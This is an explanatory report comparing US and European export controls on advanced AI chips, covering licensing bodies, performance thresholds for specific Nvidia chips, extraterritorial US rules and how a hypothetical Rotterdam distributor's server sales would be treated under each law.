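# Aligning US and European export controls on advanced AI chips

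## What export controls on AI chips are and who runs them

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Most cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its law, lists examples ranging from nuclear equipment and lasers to avionics and computers. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed its rules every year since. The EU requires export licences for some of the same chips, but under a general law on dual-use goods, and officials in the member states decide which exporters get them.

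### What the chips do, and why armies come into it

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on input data. To make it useful, developers train it by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. Nearly all of this is repetitive arithmetic, and an AI chip is a processor that does many such calculations at once. Developers link thousands of these chips into clusters to train a large model, then use the same kind of chip to run the finished model for customers.

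The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the American rules, gave the fullest official explanation of why this matters for trade policy in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS argued that the most advanced models need large clusters of advanced chips, and that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. Chips are easier to control than model designs and code, which are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to ship.

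The military case for the controls is a forecast of how AI will be used. When BIS introduced its first controls in 2022, it expected certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services to use advanced AI to make decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It expected them to build AI into autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to use it to track and surveil citizens. By 2025 it was also worried that AI could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. This forecast does not tie particular chips to particular weapons, and it hardly could, because a cluster that trains a chatbot can also train a model that sorts intercepted radio signals. An official who inspects a chip learns very little about what it will be used for, so most export control work consists of finding out about the buyer.

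US officials have also aimed to keep their country's lead over China in AI and chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." This second aim has made cooperation with Europe harder. Hmaidi and Chang write in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a comment for the German China-research institute MERICS, that Western allies also want to limit China's military build-up, but few accept an American claim to dominance in AI.

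### Licences, end users and owners

An export licence is a government's permission to export specified items. The most common form is the individual licence, which the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes as permission for one exporter to supply one end user or consignee outside the EU. The end user is whoever will use the item, not the distributor, freight agent or server maker who handles it on the way. An applicant for an EU licence must tell the authority who the end user is, which country the item is going to and what it is for, as EUR-Lex sets out, and must keep records of the export for five years.

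Take a distributor in Rotterdam that sells servers full of American-designed chips to a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur. If the Malaysian company runs the servers itself, it is the end user. In EU law the shipment is an export. In US law it is a re-export, meaning a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it can need an American licence even though nobody in the United States takes part in the sale. (EU customs law also has the word "re-export", but uses it for foreign goods that leave the Union again.)

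A holding company in Singapore might own the Malaysian firm, and a technology group in Beijing might own the holding company. The Malaysian firm would then be a subsidiary, a company that another company controls, and the Beijing group would be its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. Because a subsidiary is a separate legal person, the shipping papers would list the buyer as Malaysian. Whether the servers legally went to a Malaysian or a Chinese customer would depend on which company in the chain the law counts as the customer.

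### One American agency

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority. The State Department controls weapons exports, and the Treasury administers financial sanctions.

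CSIS sorts the agency's tools by what each one restricts. BIS can put a product on its control list, so that exporting it to certain countries requires a licence. It can put a customer, such as a foreign company or other organisation, on the Entity List, so that exporting specified items to that customer requires a licence, which is often refused. It can restrict a use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or, since 2022, the production of the most advanced chips in China. It can also restrict what American citizens and companies do to support such activities, even where no American product is involved. The foreign direct product rule extends several of these controls to goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or equipment, so an American rule can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States.

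The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works on export controls with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and the White House can intervene directly. The bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its newest chip rule, issued in November 2026, as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Still, exporters apply to a single office and consult a single rulebook.

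### One European law, many offices

The EU has had common legislation on dual-use exports since 1994. After a major revision in 2009, the present law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), or EU Dual-Use Regulation, entered into force on 9 September 2021 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2021). It applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it. Its Annex I, the common list of items that need a licence to leave the Union, has more than 1,800 entries.

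According to the regulation's preamble, the authorities of the EU's member states are responsible for individual and global licences, and each state sets its own penalties. The Rotterdam distributor therefore applies to the Dutch authorities, and a competitor in Hamburg to the German ones. Belgium divides the responsibility further, and the European Commission counts the Walloon authorities, not Belgium as a whole, among the users of the EU's electronic licensing system. The Commission updates Annex I, chairs a coordination group and collects statistics, but it does not decide whether a given shipment may go.

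Most changes to Annex I follow decisions in international groupings such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common control lists. The Commission added some advanced computing chips this way in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

According to the Commission, member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and reported 487 refusals, worth €0.2 billion. China was the largest destination for individual licences, with €9.6 billion, or 36 percent of their value. These totals are poor evidence about chips because they cover every kind of dual-use good, and nuclear equipment accounts for more of the value than electronics. The low number of refusals does not prove that officials are lax either, since exporters who expect a refusal may never apply. Still, the figures are consistent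 with a system that normally supervises trade with China, whereas American policy on advanced chips has, for most of its short history, been to stop that trade.

CSIS found in early 2025 that the EU had no counterpart to the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, and had to use its sanctions powers to restrict a particular company. Missing powers explain only part of the difference from US controls. Member states can control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used that power in 2023 to require licences for chipmaking machines. In CSIS's view, the allies' willingness to act and their capacity to enforce also matter. The regulation is now under review, and the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* set 23 July to 15 October 2026 as the period for public comment on how well it works.

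### Who counts as "Chinese military-linked"

The phrase has no single legal meaning. In its narrowest use it refers to an organisation that a government has put on a list, and for chips this usually means the Entity List. The Chinese companies on it include Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, the memory-chip maker YMTC, and Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment. Universities that do defence research are also listed. BIS adds organisations in large batches, including 140 companies in December 2024. An organisation can be listed for acting against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States, which covers much more than working for an army. A listing therefore shows that Washington has concluded that a company acts against those interests, but it does not by itself show that the company sells to the People's Liberation Army.

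Many organisations that do military work are not on any list. A firm may supply parts to an arms maker, or a laboratory may do defence research alongside civilian work. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and facilities. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, counts this policy among the reasons why it is so hard to verify how a buyer in China uses a chip. Verification is difficult partly because a buyer's business can change. A cloud company can sign a truthful statement that its customers are civilian, then take on a military research institute the following year.

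This could justify controls on the whole country, since any large Chinese technology company may be a route to the military. Or the link may be so loose that it would apply to almost any company, in which case officials should ask for evidence about the particular buyer. The US took the first approach in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to every buyer in China, military or not. It partly relaxed this policy in January 2026. BIS now reviews some sales to China case by case, and exporters must identify the downstream users and screen out military ones. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit this once the chips are in China, and military-civil fusion gives them good reason to.

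### US policy since 2022

The main steps, in order:

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips for China, and on the equipment that makes such chips.
- October 2023: after Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had sold slightly slower models to Chinese customers, BIS widened the range of chips and countries under control and required a licence anywhere in the world for buyers with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
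- January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to apply that rule, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) recorded.
- January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips for China with case-by-case review.
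- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that a licence is necessary wherever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other listed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained.

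The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, required a licence for every destination in the world but exempted the safest ones. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and a few dozen other countries, and BIS cited credible public reports that some Chinese companies had got round them by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no licence was necessary. Hmaidi and Chang describe three tiers under the rule: the United States and 18 close partners could buy freely; China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo could not buy at all; and about 120 countries in between faced quotas.

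The tiers were awkward for the EU because its single market is supposed to make borders between members irrelevant. Ten EU countries, including Germany and France, were in the top tier, and the other 17 were in the middle one. Hmaidi and Chang give the example of a cloud provider with customers in Austria. It would have had a reason to build its data centre in Germany, where it needed no permit.

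Parts of the rule had repeated or reinforced older BIS guidance. For the eighteen months between the decision not to enforce the rule and its formal removal, companies could not be sure which of those parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster.

The November 2026 rule deals with a different gap, remote access to chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without anyone shipping them to China.

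### The problem

By the time the Rotterdam distributor packs its servers, the chips inside have been through several countries. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before reaching the final customer. The distributor ships the servers to the data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur, whose owner in Singapore belongs to the group in Beijing. The Malaysian firm may keep the servers, rent them out, or sell them to a shell company, a registered company with little or no business of its own, which hides the real buyer. Dutch, Malaysian and American law may each apply to a different step, and most of the sellers know only the next buyer. A Dutch official can lawfully approve the shipment as a sale to Malaysia while BIS, with the same papers and an ownership chart, treats it as a sale to China.

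## Which chips each side controls

The Rotterdam distributor must first classify the servers, which means finding the entry, if any, that describes them on each control list. American and European law both classify AI chips by arithmetic speed, using nearly the same formula, but US controls start at a lower speed and also cover some small chips that are fast for their size.

The EU has controlled exports of AI chips above a certain speed since 15 November 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) came into force and replaced Annex I with a longer list. Older accounts often say that the EU has no control on AI chips, which was roughly true before then. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers the chips, and entry 4A507 covers computers and "electronic assemblies", such as circuit boards, that contain them. Annex I also has an entry for "neural network integrated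 circuits", which has no speed threshold. The new chip entry is one of several that the member states accepted even though the international groupings had not agreed on them unanimously, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) described the update as bringing the EU further into line with the United States, which is true of the faster AI chips but not the slower ones.

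### How both laws measure speed

Both laws use total processing performance (TPP). The EU definition is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these steps make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The speed on a datasheet normally includes that doubling already, so an exporter can multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length without doubling it again.

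The bit length is the size in bits of the larger of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, so its TPP is the same at that bit length. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest value.

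TPP counts only dense calculations. Many AI chips can also run a suitably prepared model faster by skipping some of its zeros, a technique known as exploiting sparsity. Nvidia often advertises this sparse speed, which is twice the dense speed. An exporter who used the advertised sparse figure for the older A100 would get a TPP of 9,984 instead of 4,992 and wrongly conclude that the chip was over the EU threshold.

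The exporter must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This makes classification easy because nobody has to test the chip, but it also lets a manufacturer design a chip that falls just under a threshold.

US law has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) with non-planar transistors, which nearly all modern AI chips have. BIS added the measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. The EU entry has no equivalent.

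### The American entries

The US chip entry is 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced its original four-part test with two paragraphs:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers less powerful chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

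Both paragraphs exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres. Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies containing the controlled chips. Some AI chips have encryption functions and belong under a different heading of the US list, so BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to apply the same controls there. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI processors.

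BIS has changed the entry since then, but neither its own summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's mentions new speed thresholds. The main addition is a January 2025 note (BIS, 2025) under which certain advanced logic chips count as data-centre chips under 3A090.a unless the companies handling them can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), left some chip designers with fewer ways to do so, depending on where they or their parent companies are. A designer can therefore still have to prove that a slow chip is slow, whereas under the EU entry the manufacturer's stated speed is sufficient proof.

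### The European entries

Entry 3A501.a.16 has one threshold, a TPP of 6,000 or more. It applies to each chip separately. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of almost 40,000, but no single chip in it reaches 6,000, so the server is outside 4A507. A server with one H100 is inside. (The eight-chip server might still need a licence under an older computer entry, which uses a different measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations depend on that kind of arithmetic much more than AI does.)

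Under Annex I's general notes, the controls cover used goods as well as new ones, so a second-hand H100 needs a licence too. A company also cannot avoid them by putting a listed chip inside another product, if the chip is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed. Officials decide whether it is the principal element by weighing the quantity and value of the chips and the know-how involved.

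The Commission's technical note contains a mistake in its example of how a chip can reach the threshold of 6,000. The note lists 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which is correct, and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which is wrong because 300 × 16 is 4,800. The correct 16-bit figure is 375 trillion. The American version of the note, which the customs broker Gomsa (2026) reproduces, gives 300 trillion at 16 bits as a way to reach 4,800. Most likely, someone at the Commission copied the American example and updated the 8-bit figure but not the 16-bit one.

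This discrepancy affects two widely used Nvidia chips, the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the L40S, which performs 362 trillion. Both are below the EU threshold according to the formula but above it according to the example. The formula should take precedence, since the example only illustrates it, but a careful exporter of either chip would want written confirmation from the licensing authority.

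The Commission has since revised Annex I again through Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the German trade-software company AEB, reports that the regulation expanded the list of integrated circuits in 3A501. The Brussels Times also reported additions among electronic assemblies. Neither source gives a new TPP figure. The new items may be unrelated to the 6,000 threshold, or they may extend the controls to slower AI chips, so it is unsafe to treat 6,000 as the current floor without checking the November text.

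### Seven Nvidia chips under both laws

The speeds below come from Nvidia's published specifications, halved where Nvidia gives only the sparse figure. For the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, Nvidia rates an eight-chip system at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion dense.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | US entry 3A090 | EU entry 3A501.a.16 (2025 text) |
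|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Covered | Not covered |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Not covered |
| L40S | 733 | 5,864 | 9.6 | Covered | Not covered |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Over 20 | Covered | Covered |

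Both lists cover the chips that matter most for training the largest models. The US also controls all chips with a TPP from 4,800 up to 6,000, including the A100 and L40S, but the 2025 EU text covers none of them. The A100 dates from 2020, and developers would now choose a newer chip, but companies trained a generation of large models on it and it still runs finished models well.

The US also controls chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their performance density is high enough, such as the L4. This chip has an area of only about 295 square millimetres, and its TPP is less than a third of the EU threshold. Four of them have a combined TPP of 7,760, which is above the EU threshold for a single chip, yet an exporter could send any number of them out of Europe without an EU licence for listed goods. The authorities could still step in if they knew of a military use.

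Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 changes, keeping it just under the published thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 line, and its density is just low enough to avoid the other test. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China anyway, because of the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the published thresholds alone to know everything that BIS controls.

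The EU entry may be stricter than the US one on gaming chips, because it has no exemption for them. Nvidia advertises its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by the bit length of four, gives a TPP of 6,704, which is above both the EU and US thresholds. But the 2023 US rule created a licence exception for some fast chips that are not for data centres.

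The gap's practical effect depends on enforcement. An A100 shipped from Rotterdam to Shanghai normally still needs a US re-export licence. A distributor that ships it without one breaks American law, but Dutch customs officers have much less reason to stop the shipment because the chip is not on their own control list.

### What a listing leads to in Europe

The licence requirement is a light burden for exports to close partners, because a general authorisation called EU001 lets exporters send most items in Annex I to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States without applying for each sale. The exceptions are set out in an exclusion list, mainly items related to missiles and to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 regulation replaced Annex I but left the exclusion list unchanged, so AI chips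 and the servers containing them appear to qualify.

For the rest of the world, the exporter has to apply to its national authority for a licence unless a national general authorisation covers the sale. The EU control therefore applies to more countries than the American one. For example, if the distributor wants to sell H100s to a Taiwanese company in Taipei, it needs a Dutch licence, but it does not need an American one merely because the chips are going to Taiwan.

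The US requirement applies to countries including China, Russia, most of Central Asia and much of the Middle East. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. Before November 2026, an H100 shipped from Rotterdam to a locally owned company in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence under EU law but not under US law, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

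### What a listing leads to in the United States

The January 2026 move to case-by-case review for some sales to China began with President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), does not include the payment among its conditions.

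A chip can get case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. BIS seems to have chosen both limits so that the two products it names would qualify. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. The B200 is far over the TPP limit and, at about 8,000, also over the bandwidth limit.

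Under the volume cap, the total TPP of each product sent to China and Macau can be at most half of what has gone to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale there. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers can have 200,000. That is more than 260 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that this rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H200s.

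The applicant must also show that the United States has enough of the chips, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the specifications of every shipment before it leaves, though it can test a sample from each batch.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The applicant must:

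- confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user or for work on weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access
- describe how the customer vets its own clients and protects the site where it keeps the chips
- list the remote users that the customer intends to serve who are in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, Russia or six other named places
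- verify, if the customer rents out computing power, that it will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees

An American exporter can check much of the supply information in its own sales records, but it relies largely on what a company in China tells it about the customer conditions. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely but does not explain how it would check one about a remote user inside China. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely, although a single application could cover a very large number of chips.

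The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. If the Rotterdam distributor wants to ship H200s from its warehouse to a buyer in Shanghai, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial. It does the same for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. An American exporter therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to send H200s to the Beijing group's premises in Beijing than to the data-centre company the group owns in Kuala Lumpur.

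### Why equal thresholds would not mean equal decisions

If the Commission lowered the EU threshold to 4,800 and copied the American density test, European and American officials would review the same chips but would probably still make different decisions about them.

Even if the EU adopted the same threshold as the US, a Dutch official could not use it to decide whether to approve a sale. The best evidence is what happened in January 2026. On January 14, BIS would normally have refused an application to send H200s to China, and on January 15 it would have considered the same application on its merits. The H200 and entry 3A090 were the same on both days, but the US government had changed its mind about what it wanted from the sale.

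The two sides also weigh different factors when deciding whether to allow a sale. BIS must now consider whether a sale to China would delay deliveries to American customers. Under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, national authorities take into account their international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion, but supply to European customers is not a listed factor. A Dutch official could reasonably approve a sale that BIS would refuse because chips were short in the US, or refuse one that BIS would allow because US supply was ample.

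Each of the 27 EU member states also has its own security policy. Matching thresholds would still spare exporters from classifying the same server twice with different results, and would give European customs officers their own grounds for stopping an A100 shipment. But a shared threshold only determines which sales need a licence, and most of the disagreement over sales to China is about whether to grant one.

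## How far each law reaches, and European subsidiaries of US companies

Suppose the Rotterdam distributor is a Dutch company wholly owned by a server maker in California. Whether it needs US permission for a sale depends mainly on what it is selling, and much less on who owns it. US export law applies to certain goods anywhere in the world, however many times they change hands. EU law applies to goods when they leave the EU and to a few services provided from there.

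### How US law follows an item abroad

BIS has authority over an item only if it is "subject to the EAR". Many sales of such items need no licence, but the seller has to check. Under the August 2026 version of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item outside the United States is subject to the EAR if it meets any one of three main tests.

The simplest test is US origin. A server that the US parent builds in Texas remains under US jurisdiction in Rotterdam, Kuala Lumpur and anywhere else it goes. US law also treats a shipment that passes through Malaysia on its way to China as a shipment to China.

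A foreign-made product going to China or most other countries is subject to the EAR if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled US content. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran. Only US parts and bundled software that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards the limit, so labour is excluded wherever it takes place.

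Suppose the subsidiary also builds a machine in Eindhoven and sells it to a Chinese customer for €4 million. If €900,000 of that is controlled US content, the share is 22.5 percent, which is below the limit. If it is €1.1 million, the share is 27.5 percent and the machine is subject to the EAR. The limit applies only to parts inside a finished foreign product. A US part that the company ships separately as a spare is still a US item, however little it costs.

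For some products, BIS has set the limit at zero, so a single controlled US chip brings the whole product under US jurisdiction. These products include fast foreign-made computers going to China and several kinds of chipmaking machine. The zero limit for certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

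A chip can contain no US parts at all and still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, which is about how a company made the item. The rule has eleven versions, covering everything from satellites to goods for Russia. The version for advanced chips and servers applies to items on the US list in two situations:

- The item is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, such as an American chip-design program.
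- The item comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential.

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Those machines are direct products of US technology, and TSMC could not make the H100 without them, so the chip is subject to the EAR as soon as it is made. It remains so when built into a server. A distributor several steps down the chain may not know which machines a factory used, so BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can voluntarily sign to tell customers that an item may be covered.

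The chip version has also grown. In BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), it covered chips going to a list of countries, or anywhere in the world to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this in January 2025 with "any location worldwide", and those words were still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule three months later, but the foreign direct product rule presumably still covers sales to Malaysia, because BIS's new licence requirement for that country would achieve very little if it left out chips from Taiwan.

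Another version has no chip threshold and covers a very wide range of electronics if the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few large houses. Roughly 1,500 H100s would reach that speed, by Nvidia's figures.

### Why the Dutch subsidiary is not a US person

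Other US rules restrict people, and apply even when the goods have no connection with the United States. For these rules, BIS defines a US person as any US citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A company organised under Dutch law is not a US person, even if Americans own all of it. If a US parent opened a branch in Rotterdam instead, the branch would be a US person because it is legally part of the parent.

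Congress seems to have left foreign subsidiaries out on purpose, since it included them elsewhere in the same act. For export controls, the definitions in the Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code (2020), cover only companies organised under US law. For the act's separate rules against joining foreign boycotts, the same definition also covers any foreign subsidiary that an American company controls in fact. Some Treasury sanctions also bind American-owned companies abroad.

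On 12 October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for US persons to support the production of certain chips in China. This is the most important restriction on US persons for the chip industry. CSIS points out that BIS justified it with a novel argument, that such support could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers US persons who authorise shipments of foreign-made goods to advanced chip factories in China, deliver the goods, or service them there. For some of the most advanced machines, it covers deliveries to any customer in China. Staff who only do the paperwork are exempt.

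As first written, the rule applied to American engineers at European toolmakers. BIS later exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of a list of friendly countries, including the Netherlands, unless the employer is majority-owned by a company from China or another country on a separate list. An American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker can therefore service a Dutch machine in Shanghai, unless another part of the EAR prohibits it.

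The exemption is only for individuals. If the Californian parent authorises its Dutch subsidiary to send a foreign-made machine to an advanced Chinese factory, the parent seems to need a licence, whereas a subsidiary that made the decision alone would not. A sale of that size is unlikely to go ahead without headquarters' approval, so the US-persons rule probably restricts subsidiaries more in practice than its definitions suggest. The exemption also does not cover military intelligence, so an American employee of the subsidiary needs a licence to perform any service that he or she knows may help a Chinese military-intelligence organisation.

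### What EU law covers

The EU Dual-Use Regulation applies to exporters regardless of who owns them. The exporter is normally the company that has the contract with the foreign customer and decides to send the goods out of EU customs territory. Sending controlled software or technical data abroad by e-mail is also an export.

The regulation gives authorities much less control once the goods have left the EU. A Dutch official can require the Malaysian buyer to sign a promise not to resell the servers without permission, but the EU has no general re-export licence requirement and no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. A chip that a European company designs, has made in Taiwan and sells from a subsidiary in Singapore comes under EU export control only if someone in the Union provides a controlled service or sends controlled technology.

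Brokering and technical assistance can both need a licence. Brokering means arranging a sale of dual-use goods between two countries outside the EU, or buying or selling goods in one such country for delivery to another. The regulation covers anyone who does this from EU territory. Technical assistance includes repair, assembly, testing, training and advice, and the regulation also covers people and companies established in a member state when they do this work abroad. Either service can need a licence only if the goods are listed and the authorities have told the company that the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, or the company knows this itself and reports it. Member states can add stricter rules.

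The regulation does not generally bind a European company's subsidiaries outside the Union. The EU's sanctions on Russia go a little further. Since June 2024, they have required European parent companies to make their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions. No such duty applies to ordinary dual-use exports.

### One sale under both laws

The Dutch subsidiary sells H100 servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. For now, the buyer is locally owned and has only civilian customers. A Chinese parent company would trigger the headquarters test, a US rule based on who owns the buyer. The table shows the legal position after the US changes of November 2026.

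| Version of the sale | US licence | Dutch licence |
|---|---|---|
| Servers leave from Rotterdam | Yes | Yes |
| Servers go directly from Taiwan to Malaysia | Yes | Normally no |
| Servers with a fast European AI chip and little US content leave from Rotterdam | Yes, above the US threshold | Yes, above the EU threshold |
| Engineers from Rotterdam service H100 servers already in Malaysia | Normally no | Normally no |

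In the original sale, the servers are subject to the EAR whether the parent built them in Texas or a contractor built them in Taiwan, because the chips inside are covered either way. The licence requirement for Malaysia therefore applies, and the exemption for American-owned companies does not help because it depends on who owns the buyer, not the seller. The same shipment is an export from the EU of servers on Annex I, so the subsidiary also needs a Dutch licence. Neither licence replaces the other, and BIS states that following a foreign law does not excuse a company from following the EAR.

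If the servers go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur, the result under US law is the same. Under Dutch law it changes completely, even though the same Rotterdam staff negotiate the same contract and collect the same payment. They are now brokering the sale rather than exporting from the EU, and brokering for a civilian buyer in Malaysia does not normally need a licence. Dutch officials would have examined the buyer's paperwork before a shipment from Rotterdam, but they may never learn of this sale. If the servers changed ships in Rotterdam, the authorities could stop them, but only if they suspected the kinds of use that trigger the brokering rule.

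The 25 percent test for US content hardly matters for advanced chips, even when a European company designs them. Suppose a firm in Munich designs a chip as fast as the H100, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells servers in which controlled US parts make up 5 percent of the value. The servers easily pass the test, but the foreign direct product rule still applies because TSMC made the chip with American machines and the Munich firm very probably designed it with American software. Moving production to a new factory in Germany would not help unless that factory used no American equipment.

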